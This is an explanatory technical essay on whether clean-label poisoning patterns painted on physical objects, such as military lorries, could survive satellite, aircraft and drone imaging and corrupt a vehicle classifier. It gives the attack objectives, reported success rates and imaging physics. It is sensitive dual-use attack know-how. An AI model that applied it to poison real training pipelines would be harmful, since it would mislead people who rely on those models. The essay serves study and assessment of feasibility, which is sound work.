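# Whether clean-label poisons built into physical objects survive aerial and satellite imaging

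## The question, and what has to survive

Clean-label poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through correctly labeled training images. The attacker makes a small, computed change to some of the images. They still look normal to the people who label them, but training on them gives the model a fault the attacker chose. Researchers have shown this repeatedly by editing the pixel values in image files and training on those same values. It is far less clear whether the change could instead be made to a physical object and reach the training set only through a photograph from a drone, an aircraft or a satellite.

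Suppose an army parks forty lorries in the open, each in a paint pattern that an optimisation program computed. The other side photographs them from above. Its analysts correctly label each one "lorry" and add the pictures to the training set of a model that sorts vehicles by type. Months later they run the model on a photograph of a rocket launcher in ordinary paint, and the model classifies it as a lorry, even though nobody broke into their computers.

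Such a model is a function with very many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds it labelled images, measures how far its answers are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. During deployment, the weights stay fixed and the model labels new images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these two stages to separate the main kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and changes an input to the finished model, so a pattern painted on the launcher to make the model call it a lorry would count as evasion. Paint could serve either attack, depending on whether a photograph of the painted object ends up in a training set.

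In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses training images to teach the model to connect a pattern or object, called the trigger, with a chosen answer. The attacker later puts the trigger in front of the camera to get that answer. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A backdoor can also be clean-label, which means the attacker has no control over the labels.

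The lorries contain no trigger. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) lists four characteristics of attacks of this kind: the attacker constrains the change to each image, adds no trigger at any stage, leaves the labels unchanged, and does not degrade the model's general performance. The last makes the attack hard to notice, because the defender's routine accuracy check comes back normal.

The constraint is usually a perturbation bound, written ε. An ordinary image stores each colour of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most ε, often 8 or 16, which is about 3 or 6 per cent of the range. The bound keeps the picture looking ordinary to the person labelling it. An attacker who paints a physical object could in principle start with much more contrast than 8 levels in 255, because an analyst would still label a lorry painted in loud zigzags as a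 lorry. But contrast shrinks on the way to the camera, and the analyst may leave out a picture if the paint looks strange enough.

The ground sample distance limits how much of the pattern an image can record. Penn State's *Resolution*, a page of course notes, defines it as the side of one square pixel measured on the ground. EO College's *The Resolutions* explains that it generally gets coarser as the platform gets higher. Orbital Radar's *ground sample distance*, a glossary entry, puts it at about 0.30 metres for the sharpest commercial satellites, about 3 metres for Planet's PlanetScope satellites and 10 metres for the European Sentinel-2. A lorry 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide therefore covers some 220 pixels in the sharpest commercial satellite image and about two in a PlanetScope image. In a Sentinel-2 image it fills a fifth of one pixel, so essentially no pattern is recorded.

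### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "clean-label" and the best-known early method. Koh and Liang had demonstrated a similar attack in 2017, with a success rate of 57%. A neural network's layers turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those numbers. The method exploits the fact that two pictures can look quite different to a person but have almost the same features.

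The attacker picks a target image t, the one the model should later get wrong, and a base image b from the class where t should end up. The poison p is then the solution to

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

where f(x) stands for the features of image x. The first term pulls the poison's features onto the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and β sets how closely. If the target is an aeroplane and the base a frog, the result looks like a frog to anyone labelling it while its features lie among those of the aeroplanes. Hence "feature collision".

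The poison's correct label causes the model to misclassify the target. The labeller marks the poison as a frog, which it is, but in feature space it lies on the aeroplane side of the boundary. Training shifts the boundary until the poison falls on the frog side, matching its label. The target lies right next to the poison, so it ends up on the frog side too. Because the target was never in the training set, training does not correct the error.

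Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on transfer learning, where the victim takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that one. They used InceptionV3, a large public network, with 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish, and a single poison. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while accuracy on other images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2%. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. The attack did just as well with ε at only 2. They attribute the high success rate to the last layer having 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

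When the victim instead retrained all the layers, which the paper calls end-to-end training, a single poison failed on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Retraining changed how the early layers computed features, while the boundary hardly moved. The poison's features returned to the frogs and the target's stayed with the aeroplanes, which removed the overlap that the poison depended on.

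To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues made fifty poisons, each from a different base image, and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base class was dogs. With aeroplanes as targets and frogs as the base class, it succeeded on 53% of random targets and 70% of the fifty aeroplanes that the clean model classified with the least confidence. The attack needed the optimisation, the varied base images and the blended copy together.

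Later tests found the attack less reliable. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt the end-to-end experiment and measured 92% success with fifty poisons. The rate fell to 51% when the victim's training included random flips and crops, which is ordinary practice, and to 7% when they left training unchanged but mirrored the target image. They also found that the original method, which penalises pixel changes but sets no hard limit on them, could make an image of a cat unrecognisable. On their standard benchmark, with ε at 8, feature collision worked 22% of the time against a frozen network that the attacker knew and 7% of the time against networks the attacker had not seen. It worked 1.33% of the time when the victim trained from random starting weights.

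The mirrored-target result is perhaps the most worrying of these numbers for an attacker using painted lorries. The attack aims at one exact image, but the photograph of the launcher does not exist yet when the painting starts, and it will differ from any stand-in by far more than a flip. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw the same lesson, using a blue Toyota as their example. The idea comes from Poison Frogs, whose 100% success rate was measured in one very favourable setup.

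### Two levels of optimisation

Feature collision is a shortcut. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, write out the attacker's full problem, as do Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*. For a single target, and in the notation of the second paper, it is

$$\min_{\Delta} \; L\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{adv}\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

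In the right-hand part, the victim has N images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss L of the model F. Some of the images carry a perturbation Δᵢ no larger than ε. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses these perturbations so that the trained weights give the target xᵗ the wrong label yᵃᵈᵛ. The victim's optimisation is nested inside the attacker's, so each pixel the attacker alters in principle changes the outcome of the victim's training.

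Evasion has one level. In the form that Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, give in their review of the field, it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

and θ is simply given. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss of a model whose weights will not move. This is a much easier problem, and success at it does not imply success at the other, because in poisoning the model gets to adapt.

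Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for large networks because it requires tracing the effect of each pixel through an entire training run. Huang and colleagues approximate the solution by looking two training steps ahead on 24 surrogate models, the attacker's stand-ins for the victim's model. Geiping and colleagues use less computation by shaping the poisons so that training on them adjusts the network's weights in the same direction as training it to mislabel the target would. On an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε at 16, their method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% for the Poison Frogs objective in the same framework. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, poisoning 0.05% of the images with ε at 8 gave 80% success against a network of the same depth.

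So the digital attack can work even against full retraining. It is less dependable when the attacker does not know the victim's model, and an army could hardly count on knowing it. In the standard benchmark, poisons that Geiping and colleagues built on one architecture worked 45% of the time against that architecture and 8% of the time against an older, different one. Including both architectures among the surrogate models raised the 8% to 35%. In a trial on Google's commercial training service, whose models they could not inspect, the wrong label ranked first in one of five runs, even with ε at 32.

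A digital attacker can add a change Δᵢ directly to each image file xᵢ. An attacker who paints an object instead chooses a surface pattern s, and each training image becomes g(s, cᵢ), where cᵢ represents the sun, angle, haze, camera and software for that photograph. The attacker has to choose s before any of the photographs are taken, without knowing the cᵢ, and doesn't control how many photographs are kept or how they are cropped by whoever builds the training set.

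In tests on CIFAR-10 by Geiping and colleagues, poisons worked in every trial when the victim trained on unaltered images. Success fell to 32.5% when the victim applied random flips and crops, then rose to 91.25% when the attackers included similar changes in their own optimisation. These averages come from ten poison-and-target pairs, so the 32.5% figure in particular is rough. The results suggest that small geometric changes can ruin a poison, but that designing the poison for those changes can restore its effect. It is unclear whether this would also work for the effects of weather and lenses, since a computer can reproduce a flip or a crop exactly but can only estimate the future haze over a field.

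### What lies between the paint and the training set

The function g stands for the imaging chain, everything between the object and the training image. In order:

1. Surface: paint or print reproduces only some colours and some fineness of detail, and dirt and wear alter both.
2. Light: sun, cloud and shadow determine how brightly each part of the pattern shows.
3. Air: haze adds stray light and lowers contrast.
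4. Optics: the lens or mirror blurs fine detail.
5. Sensor: each pixel averages the light from its patch of ground, in a few bands of colour, and rounds the result to a fixed number of levels.
6. Processing: software corrects the geometry, resizes the picture and cuts it into pieces.
7. Compression: the file format discards detail to save space.

A painted poison can fail any of three tests. The pixel test is whether the finished image file still differs measurably from a photograph of the same lorry in plain paint. The feature test is whether that difference still changes the features that a model computes. The training test is whether a model trained on those photographs, mixed in with all the clean ones, then makes the intended error on the intended target.

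A pattern that fails the pixel test cannot work, but one that passes may still fail a later test. Broad stripes may survive the whole imaging chain without shifting the features, because the blur has removed the fine structure that the optimisation relied on. In the end-to-end experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, the single poison's features almost exactly matched the target's, so it passed the feature test, but it failed the training test because the network relearned its early layers.

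Most of the published evidence concerns the pixel test and the feature test, and most of it comes from work on evasion. A printed pattern that fools a finished detector from the air has passed both tests for that detector. This doesn't show whether the pattern would pass the training test, because the detector's weights never changed. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in backdoor research on satellite and aerial images, which had used only digital files. They listed physical backdoors for Earth observation as an open question, with illumination, distortion and shadow among the obstacles. Some researchers outside that field have trained models on photographs of real trigger objects. Their work does address the training test, but the trigger object is in plain view and has to appear again at deployment.

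## What optics, air and sensor leave of a pattern on the ground

Physics can settle much of the pixel test before anyone trains a model. A useful example is a panel that Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed for car roofs to test evasion of an aerial detector, in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. The panel measures 1189 by 841 mm, almost exactly one square metre, and its design has 200 by 160 coloured cells, each about 6 by 5 mm. Suppose the design were instead a poison perturbation, photographed by a satellite, an aircraft or a drone.

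### Paint, sun and haze

In the computer, the design is a table of numbers. On the roof it is a set of reflectances, the share of incoming light that each cell sends back at each wavelength. Black ink reflects a little light and white paper absorbs a little, so printing narrows the range, and no printer can make every colour on a screen. Du and colleagues allowed for this while optimising, by adding a penalty called the non-printability score:

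$$NPS = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \|p_{u,v} - c\|_2$$

Here p is the colour of the cell at position (u, v) and C is the set of colours the printer can make. The penalty pulls each cell towards its nearest printable colour, which leaves the attacker fewer designs to choose from. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) point to a similar limit for sensors with many colour bands. An attacker may not be able to set each band freely, because real materials reflect light only in certain combinations.

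Sunlight then sets the strength of the signal. Kuester (2016), in *Radiometric Use of WorldView-3 Imagery*, a technical note for users of one of the sharpest commercial satellites, gives the standard conversion from the light a sensor receives to reflectance:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi L d^2}{E \cos\theta}$$

L is the light arriving at the sensor in one colour band, E is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, d is the distance to the sun relative to its average, and θ is the angle between the sun and the vertical. For a given surface, L is therefore proportional to the cosine of θ. With the sun 21 degrees from overhead, the panel gets 93% of the light it would get with the sun directly overhead, and at 60 degrees it gets half. Light and dark cells dim by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the difference between them shrinks and becomes harder to distinguish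 from the sensor's noise.

Kuester cautions that the formula leaves out terrain, the atmosphere and how a surface's reflectance changes with the directions of the sun and camera. A shiny panel can produce glare in one photograph and show its colours in the next. That could matter for designs on coated paper, such as those photographed from about 40 and 60 metres up in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026).

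The air weakens the pattern in two ways. It absorbs or scatters away part of the light from the panel, and it scatters sunlight into the camera that never touched the panel. Remote-sensing texts call the stray part path radiance. A simple model is

$$L = \tau\,\frac{\rho E_g}{\pi} + L_p$$

where E_g is the sunlight reaching the ground, τ the share of the panel's light that gets through to the camera, and L_p the path radiance. The usual measure of contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts divided by their sum. Take cells that reflect 50% and 5% of the light, which gives a contrast of 0.82 on the ground. If the air passes 80% of their light and adds as much again as a surface reflecting 10% would, the camera receives the equivalent of 50% and 14%, and the contrast drops to 0.56. These values for the air are illustrative, and real ones vary from day to day.

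Software can subtract an estimate of the path radiance, which Kuester recommends as the minimum correction. In the example, this would restore the contrast to 0.82, but it would not recover the 20% of the panel's own light that the air removed or remove the noise that came with the stray light. Standard products also leave some haze in the image. According to Airbus' *Pléiades Neo User Guide* (2023), which covers two satellites in the same class as WorldView-3, the company's reflectance products correct for scattering by air molecules but not for haze, thin cloud, pollution or blown sand. A drone at 60 metres has so little air below it that the air's effect hardly matters.

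### Blur and the modulation transfer function

Every lens or mirror spreads a point of light into a small spot, and the spots from neighbouring cells overlap. The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes the effect on a pattern by giving the share of contrast that the imaging system keeps for stripes of each fineness. South Dakota State University's notes on testing satellite cameras define it as the normalised Fourier transform of the spot. A Fourier transform breaks a shape down into waves of different fineness.

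The MTF is close to 1 for very broad stripes and falls towards 0 as the stripes get finer, until the remaining contrast is smaller than the noise. *Enhancing Image Resolution* (2024), a simulation study for the Indian satellites Resourcesat-3S and 3SA, treats that point as the limit beyond which detail cannot be distinguished from noise.

Engineers count fineness in cycles per pixel, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark one. The Nyquist frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or stripes exactly one pixel wide, and it is the finest pattern that a grid of pixels can represent properly. Even a perfect pixel weakens such stripes, because it averages all the light that falls on its square. *Measurement of the Resolution of the Timepix4 Detector* (2024), which concerns a detector for electron microscopes but uses the same general definitions, gives the MTF of a perfect pixel as a sinc function.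 With f in cycles per pixel, that is

$$MTF_{pixel}(f) = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi f)}{\pi f}\right|$$

Stripes two pixels wide keep 90% of their contrast, and stripes one pixel wide keep 64% if they line up with the pixel grid. If the one-pixel stripes are offset by half a pixel, each pixel covers half a light stripe and half a dark one, and the image is plain grey. Stripes half a pixel wide average to grey however they line up with the grid.

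The telescope imposes a harder limit. Light spreads as it passes through any opening, so a mirror of width D at height H cannot image anything finer than D/(λH) cycles per metre on the ground, where λ is the wavelength. Maxar's data sheet *WorldView-4* (2020) describes a sister satellite, now out of service, with a mirror 1.1 metres wide and an orbit 617 km up. For light in the middle of the sensor's range, at 625 nanometres, the limit is 2.85 cycles per metre, or one cycle every 35 cm. The finest cycle on the panel is two cells, about 12 mm, and imaging it from that orbit would require a mirror about 32 metres wide. Later processing cannot recover the individual cells, because their image never forms on the sensor.

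The same arithmetic gives the maximum contrast that can survive at the sampling limit. With 31 cm pixels, a perfect mirror of that size would pass about 32% of the contrast of stripes one pixel wide, and a perfect pixel would pass 64% of that, leaving about 20%. A real telescope passes less because a secondary mirror blocks part of the opening and the focus is never exact.

Motion adds a little blur to satellite images and can add more to drone images. A satellite that circles the Earth in 97 minutes crosses 31 cm of ground in about 45 millionths of a second. Its sensor builds the image row by row as the ground passes, and the Pléiades Neo sensor adds up the light from several rows in step with the movement. Airbus commits to keeping the remaining jitter below 0.2 of a pixel, which by the sinc formula would reduce contrast at the Nyquist frequency by less than 2%. If a drone flies at 10 metres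 per second and its shutter stays open for a thousandth of a second, the image smears by 1 cm. That can be a whole pixel, and the smear then removes as much contrast as the pixel's averaging does.

Measurements of satellites in orbit include all these effects at once. Cantrell, Christopherson and colleagues (2021) tested WorldView-3 for the US Geological Survey (USGS) by examining sharp edges in its pictures. Their *System Characterization Report on the WorldView-3 Imager* gives an MTF at the Nyquist frequency of 0.179 in the blue band, 0.185 in green, 0.180 in red and 0.093 in one of the near-infrared bands. Stripes one pixel wide therefore lose more than four fifths of their contrast in the visible colours and about nine tenths in that near-infrared band. The report gives no figure for the sharper black-and-white band. USGS's *System Characterization Report on the Pléiades Neo Imager* (2023)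 puts the MTF of the colour bands between 0.22 and 0.34.

### Pixel sizes from orbit, aircraft and drones

The ground sample distance equals the camera's height times the spacing of its pixels, divided by the focal length of its lens. For a satellite, it is simpler to multiply the height by the angle each pixel covers. Each Pléiades Neo pixel covers 0.476 millionths of a radian, which spans 30 cm from a height of 630 km. Cantrell and colleagues and Kuester both give WorldView-3's ground sample distance as 31 cm in black and white and 1.24 metres in colour when the satellite looks straight down. Both systems are still in use. NASA's *WorldView-3 Level 1B Panchromatic Satellite Imagery* lists WorldView-3 as still collecting images and gives its operator's new name, Vantor, while Airbus expects to supply 30 cm images until at least 2031.

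Satellites often view the ground at an angle, which makes each pixel cover a larger area. For Pléiades Neo, Airbus gives an average pixel size of 39 cm at 30 degrees and 69 cm at 50 degrees. According to Maxar, WorldView-4's pixels reached one metre at 56 degrees, so the whole panel would have filled a single pixel. A pattern designed for 30 cm pixels may therefore be captured with half that detail.

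The ground pixel size of images from aircraft and drones depends on the height the pilot chooses. A camera with a 100 mm lens and sensor pixels 4 micrometres apart, a common spacing, gives 15 cm pixels from 3,750 metres and 5 cm pixels from 1,250 metres. Du and colleagues flew a drone at 60 metres with a 24 mm lens, which would give pixels of about 1 cm with the same sensor spacing. Pixels from the best commercial satellites are roughly thirty times as wide as those from a low drone, and cover roughly nine hundred times the area.

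### The panel, averaged

What follows is arithmetic, and it flatters the attacker by leaving out haze, blur and noise. Let each cell of the panel differ from a plain colour by 8 grey levels, up or down at random and independently of its neighbours. When a pixel averages n such cells, most of the ups and downs cancel. The variance of each change is 64, so the variance of their sum is 64n, and dividing the sum by n leaves an average whose typical size is

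$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A 30 cm pixel covers 90,000 square millimetres and a cell covers 31.25, so the pixel averages 2,880 cells together. This shrinks the changes of 8 levels to 0.15 of a level.

| Pixel width | Pixels covering the panel | Cells per pixel | What is left of random changes of 8 levels | What is left of random black and white cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 4.0 by 2.8 | 2,880 | 0.15 levels | 2.4 levels |
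| 15 cm | 7.9 by 5.6 | 720 | 0.30 levels | 4.8 levels |
| 1 cm | 119 by 84 | 3.2 | 4.5 levels | 71 levels |

The last column replaces the faint changes with the strongest possible ones, where each cell is fully black or fully white. Most of that pattern would still be obvious from a low drone. From orbit, it becomes an almost even grey, with less variation than the usual digital bound of 8.

A residue of 0.15 of a level can still alter the image, although rounding to whole levels produces a typical error of 0.29 of a level, about twice as large. In a file with 256 levels, the pattern would change one or two of the panel's eleven or so pixels, each by a single level. Rounding at the sensor need not erase the pattern, because the sensor records finer steps. WorldView-3 records 11 bits, or 2,048 levels, and Pléiades Neo records 12 bits, or 4,096 levels. If both files used their full range, the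 residue would be about 1.2 steps on the first and 2.4 on the second.

Noise would probably hide the pattern. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number a pixel catches varies from one exposure to the next by about the square root of the count. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons varies by about 100, or 1%. On a mid-grey surface, that is about 1.3 brightness levels, more than eight times what is left of the pattern.

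Forty faint copies of one pattern in a training set would not add up to overcome the noise, because the copies would not match. The pixel grid falls in a different position on the panel in each photograph, and a shift of half a pixel in both directions replaces three quarters of the pattern cells in every pixel. With a random pattern, the average within each pixel therefore differs between photographs.

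A single smooth wave, running from light to dark and back along the long side of the panel, keeps much more of its contrast than the random cells do. At 30 cm per pixel, the wave is about four pixels long. Neighbouring cells are nearly alike, so averaging them changes little. A perfect pixel alone keeps 90% of the contrast, and a perfect pixel combined with an ideal mirror like WorldView-4's keeps about 57%. A wave of ±8 levels would still be about ±4.5 levels in the image, thirty times what remains of the random cells. A wave from full black to full white would span about 145 levels in the image, and anyone looking would see it.

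The difference comes from the scale at which each pattern varies. A random design's variation is spread evenly over all spatial frequencies, from a single wave across the panel to cells that alternate every 12 mm, and nearly all of it is too fine for the pixels to record. A 30 cm pixel keeps only one part in 2,880 of the variance. Most of a smooth design's variation is in broad shapes. Other designs fall between these two. If the random cells changed together in blocks of ten by ten, each block about 6 by 5 cm, a 30 cm pixel would average about 29 blocks and keep 1.5 levels of variation.

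An optimised pattern falls somewhere between random and perfectly smooth. Du and colleagues added a second penalty, total variation, to make their patches easier to realise physically. It grows with the differences between neighbouring cells and so favours smooth designs. Based on the arithmetic, this penalty would probably help even more with patches imaged from orbit.

A smooth pattern, however, gives the attacker far fewer values to adjust than were available in the attacks that worked so well on image files. At 30 cm per pixel, an attacker with this panel controls about a dozen brightness values, whereas an attacker editing a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, controls 3,072.

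### Colour is coarser than brightness

The table is based on the assumption that every pixel measures every colour. Many satellites instead record fine detail in black and white, using one wide band called panchromatic, and measure colours separately with larger pixels. A narrow colour band lets in less light, and a larger pixel makes up for it. For the WorldView-3 satellite, Disasters Charter's *Worldview-3* lists about 35,000 detectors across the panchromatic image and 9,300 across the colour one, a ratio of nearly four to one.

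A colour pixel 1.24 metres wide covers 1.54 square metres. The panel covers 1.00 square metre, so at best it fills 65% of one pixel, and car roof or tarmac fills the rest. More often it will lie across two or four pixels. All 32,000 cells merge into one average colour, and random changes of 8 levels shrink to about 0.03 of a level. The lorry from the opening example is larger but still covers only about 14 colour pixels on Pléiades Neo.

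Someone who opens the delivered file will not notice this, because the file usually shows colour at 30 cm. Software produces that picture by pan-sharpening, which Airbus (2022) describes as the most common processing applied to its optical images. One simple method enlarges the colour picture to the fine grid and then corrects the brightness of each small pixel:

$$C_{sharp} = C_{coarse} \times \frac{P}{P_{coarse}}$$

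C is the value of one colour, P is the panchromatic brightness of the small pixel, and P_coarse is the average brightness over the large pixel. Airbus uses a proprietary method, but it starts from the same two kinds of measurement. Each large pixel covers 16 small ones, so the sharpened picture has 48 colour values in that area, which the software derives from 16 brightness measurements and three colour measurements.

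This prevents an attacker from using patterns that depend on fine colour differences. A digital poison can raise the red in one pixel and lower the blue in the next, but on the ground, a red cell and a green cell of equal panchromatic brightness would look the same in the image unless each colour filled an area comparable to a colour pixel. Equal brightness is also hard to judge by eye, because the panchromatic bands of both satellites run from 450 to 800 nanometres and human vision fades at around 700. Two paints that match in daylight may differ in the image if one reflects more near-infrared light.

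Ordinary drone cameras have a milder version of the problem. Most have a mosaic of filters over the sensor, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. The sensor measures red and blue only at every second pixel in each direction. With 1 cm pixels, that spacing is still fine enough to record much of a pattern whose shapes are several centimetres across.

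### From the sensor to the delivered file

Software on the ground usually changes every pixel of a satellite image before a customer receives it. Airbus restores and denoises the panchromatic band. Restoration partly reverses the blur, which strengthens both the remaining fine contrast and the noise. Denoising then smooths weak, irregular variation. It would probably also smooth out a faint random pattern, which looks much like noise, while a broad wave should pass with little loss.

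Orthorectification comes next, if the customer orders it. The software uses a terrain model to move each part of the image to its correct place on a north-up map. The old pixels do not line up with the new grid, so the software computes each new value from several old ones, in Airbus' case with a smooth curve called a spline. A panel that covered four pixels by three becomes a slightly different mixture of the same values, and the mixture depends on the satellite's direction of travel that day. Airbus delivers these images at a fixed 30 cm per pixel even if the satellite was pointed sideways and its raw pixels averaged 39 cm, in which case the extra pixels add no detail.

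CATALYST's *Pleiades Neo*, a page of software documentation, lists panchromatic and sharpened images at 15 cm per pixel, produced with a deep-learning model. Airbus says an in-house algorithm sharpens details and brightens colours in this product, which it calls HD15. The satellite still measured 30 cm pixels, so the top row of the table applies. A network that fills in likely detail might also alter what remained of a pattern, in ways that nobody painting the panel could predict.

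Tone adjustment changes what a grey level represents. For its "Display" images, Airbus applies a colour curve and reduces the data to 8 bits, after which the original values cannot be recovered from the file. Kuester warns that WorldView-3 products with an adjusted dynamic range may also have undergone non-linear changes. Tone adjustment can help the attacker. If a dull scene uses only 64 of the 256 grey levels and software stretches it across the full range, a residue of 0.15 grey levels becomes 0.6. The noise grows by the same factor, so the pattern is no easier to detect, but it is more likely to survive rounding.

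Compression is the last step. Airbus offers its files in JPEG 2000 format, either lossless at about 8 bits per pixel or lossy at 3.5. For the lossy version it allows a "spectral effect" of one part in a thousand. If that refers to the full range of values, it equals a quarter of a level on the 8-bit scale, which is more than what remains of the random cells at 30 cm and far less than what remains of the broad wave. Airbus says neither version harms image quality, which is probably true for people viewing the images. Experiments on files are needed to measure how compression affects a model's response to a perturbed image.

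### What the arithmetic cannot settle

These calculations apply only to the pixel test, and a network's response is not proportional to the change in grey levels. Against a frozen network, Shafahi and colleagues needed changes of only 2 levels when they could set every pixel of the image. Changes several times as large may have no effect if they are limited to a dozen brightness values. Real vehicles carry stripes, lettering and dirt, and a model trained on many of them may have learned to ignore the kind of broad, high-contrast marking that remains visible in satellite images.

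Czaja and colleagues simulated evasion attacks rather than poisoning. They pasted square patches made of half-metre cells into satellite photographs of 66 sites, using the recorded ground sample distance to scale each patch. When they designed the patch on four images of a site, a patch 30 metres wide made the classifier give the chosen wrong answer 31.3% of the time, and one 50 metres wide did so 53.1% of the time. Success rose with the number of pixels the patch covered, which fits the idea that an attacker needs enough pixels to work with. But these patches were as wide as large buildings, and at 30 cm per pixel even the smaller one would cover about 10,000 pixels.

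Contrast alone explains little about whether a patch fools the classifier. Two of their photographs are very similar and show the same helicopter pad with the same patch in plain view, yet the classifier labelled one "office building" and the other, correctly, "helipad".

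## Tests that compress, blur and resize perturbed image files

The size of a change in grey levels does not predict how a network will respond to it, so researchers have measured the response directly. They take perturbed image files, compress, blur or resize them, and check how much of the effect remains. The older experiments test whether the processed images still fool a network that has already been trained. Most of the newer ones process poisoned images and then train a model on them.

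### Printing a perturbation and photographing it

Early work on evasion fed the perturbed file directly into the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) first printed the perturbed images on an office printer and photographed the prints with a phone. They perturbed ImageNet photographs in three ways and used Inception v3 as the classifier, the network that Shafahi and colleagues later poisoned.

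The fast method takes a single step. For each pixel value, it works out whether an increase or a decrease would raise the network's loss J, and moves the value by the full ε in that direction:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

The basic iterative method changes each pixel by one grey level at a time and recalculates the direction of change after each step. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the class that the network rates least likely for that image. With ε at 16, the network correctly classified 36.3% of the image files made with the fast method, but only 1.0% of those made with the least-likely-class method.

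The team printed clean and perturbed images on the same sheets at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the sheets by hand, roughly straight on and in normal indoor light. Software then used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out the images. To measure what the process did to the attack, they defined a destruction rate:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)}$$

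C is 1 if the network gives an image its correct label y and 0 if it does not, and T is the processing. The denominator counts the images that the network got right when clean and wrong when perturbed. The numerator counts how many of those it gets right again after the processing. For randomly chosen images, printing and photographing gave these rates:

| Largest change ε | Fast method | Basic iterative method | Least-likely-class method |
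|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Each experiment started with only 102 images, and the 12.5% figure is based on about fifty of them. Despite these small samples, it is clear enough that larger perturbations mostly survived better, and that the method that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed.

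In a second set of experiments, the team kept only images that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence before printing, as a careful attacker might. With ε at 16, this selection lowered the fast method's destruction rate to 5.1% but raised the basic iterative method's from 40.4% to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle relationships between exact pixel values, which photographing the prints disrupts. An attacker who tests designs only on a computer could therefore choose the ones least likely to work when painted.

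The destruction rate can make an attack look more robust than it is, because it counts only images that return to the correct label. If a photo is so poor that the network would have misclassified the clean picture too, the perturbation still counts as having survived. Comparing accuracy on perturbed and clean photos avoids this problem. For the least-likely-class method at ε of 16, the network classified 60.0% of the perturbed photos correctly and 71.1% of the clean ones, so the attack still did some harm. At ε of 2 the figures were 68.6% and 71.6%, so the attack had more or less vanished, given how small the samples were.

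To find out which part of the process destroyed the perturbations, the team applied single operations to 1,000 image files with ε at 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the perturbations from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% from the least-likely-class method. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80 or 90% for the iterative methods. Perturbations from the fast method again survived best. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports that even JPEG compression at quality 10, which is very low, destroyed at most 30% of the fast method's successful perturbations.

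The brightness result suggests that a poison painted on a lorry is somewhat more likely to survive, since sun and tone adjustment mostly change brightness and contrast. But the blur result suggests that blur, which is unavoidable from the air, would weaken the poison, because poison perturbations also come from long iterative optimisation.

### What JPEG removes

JPEG discards detail in a way that hits small, fine perturbations hardest. As *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) summarises the procedure, the encoder separates brightness from colour and reduces the resolution of the colour part. It then describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of waves of different fineness, divides the strength of each wave by a constant, and rounds to a whole number. When a program opens the file, a wave of strength F has become

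$$F' = q \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F}{q}\right)$$

where q is the constant for that wave. In the standard table for brightness at quality 75, q is between 5 and 8 for the broadest waves and about 50 for the finest.

A perturbation that randomly moves every pixel up or down by ε changes the strength of each wave by roughly ε. Natural pictures contain little of the finest waves, so when ε is 8, their strength goes from about 0 to about 8. That is well under half their q of 50, so it rounds back to 0. The broad waves have small values of q, so much of the change to them survives. When ε is 1, even the broad waves usually round to the same value as they would without the perturbation. An optimised perturbation is not random, so this is only a guide.

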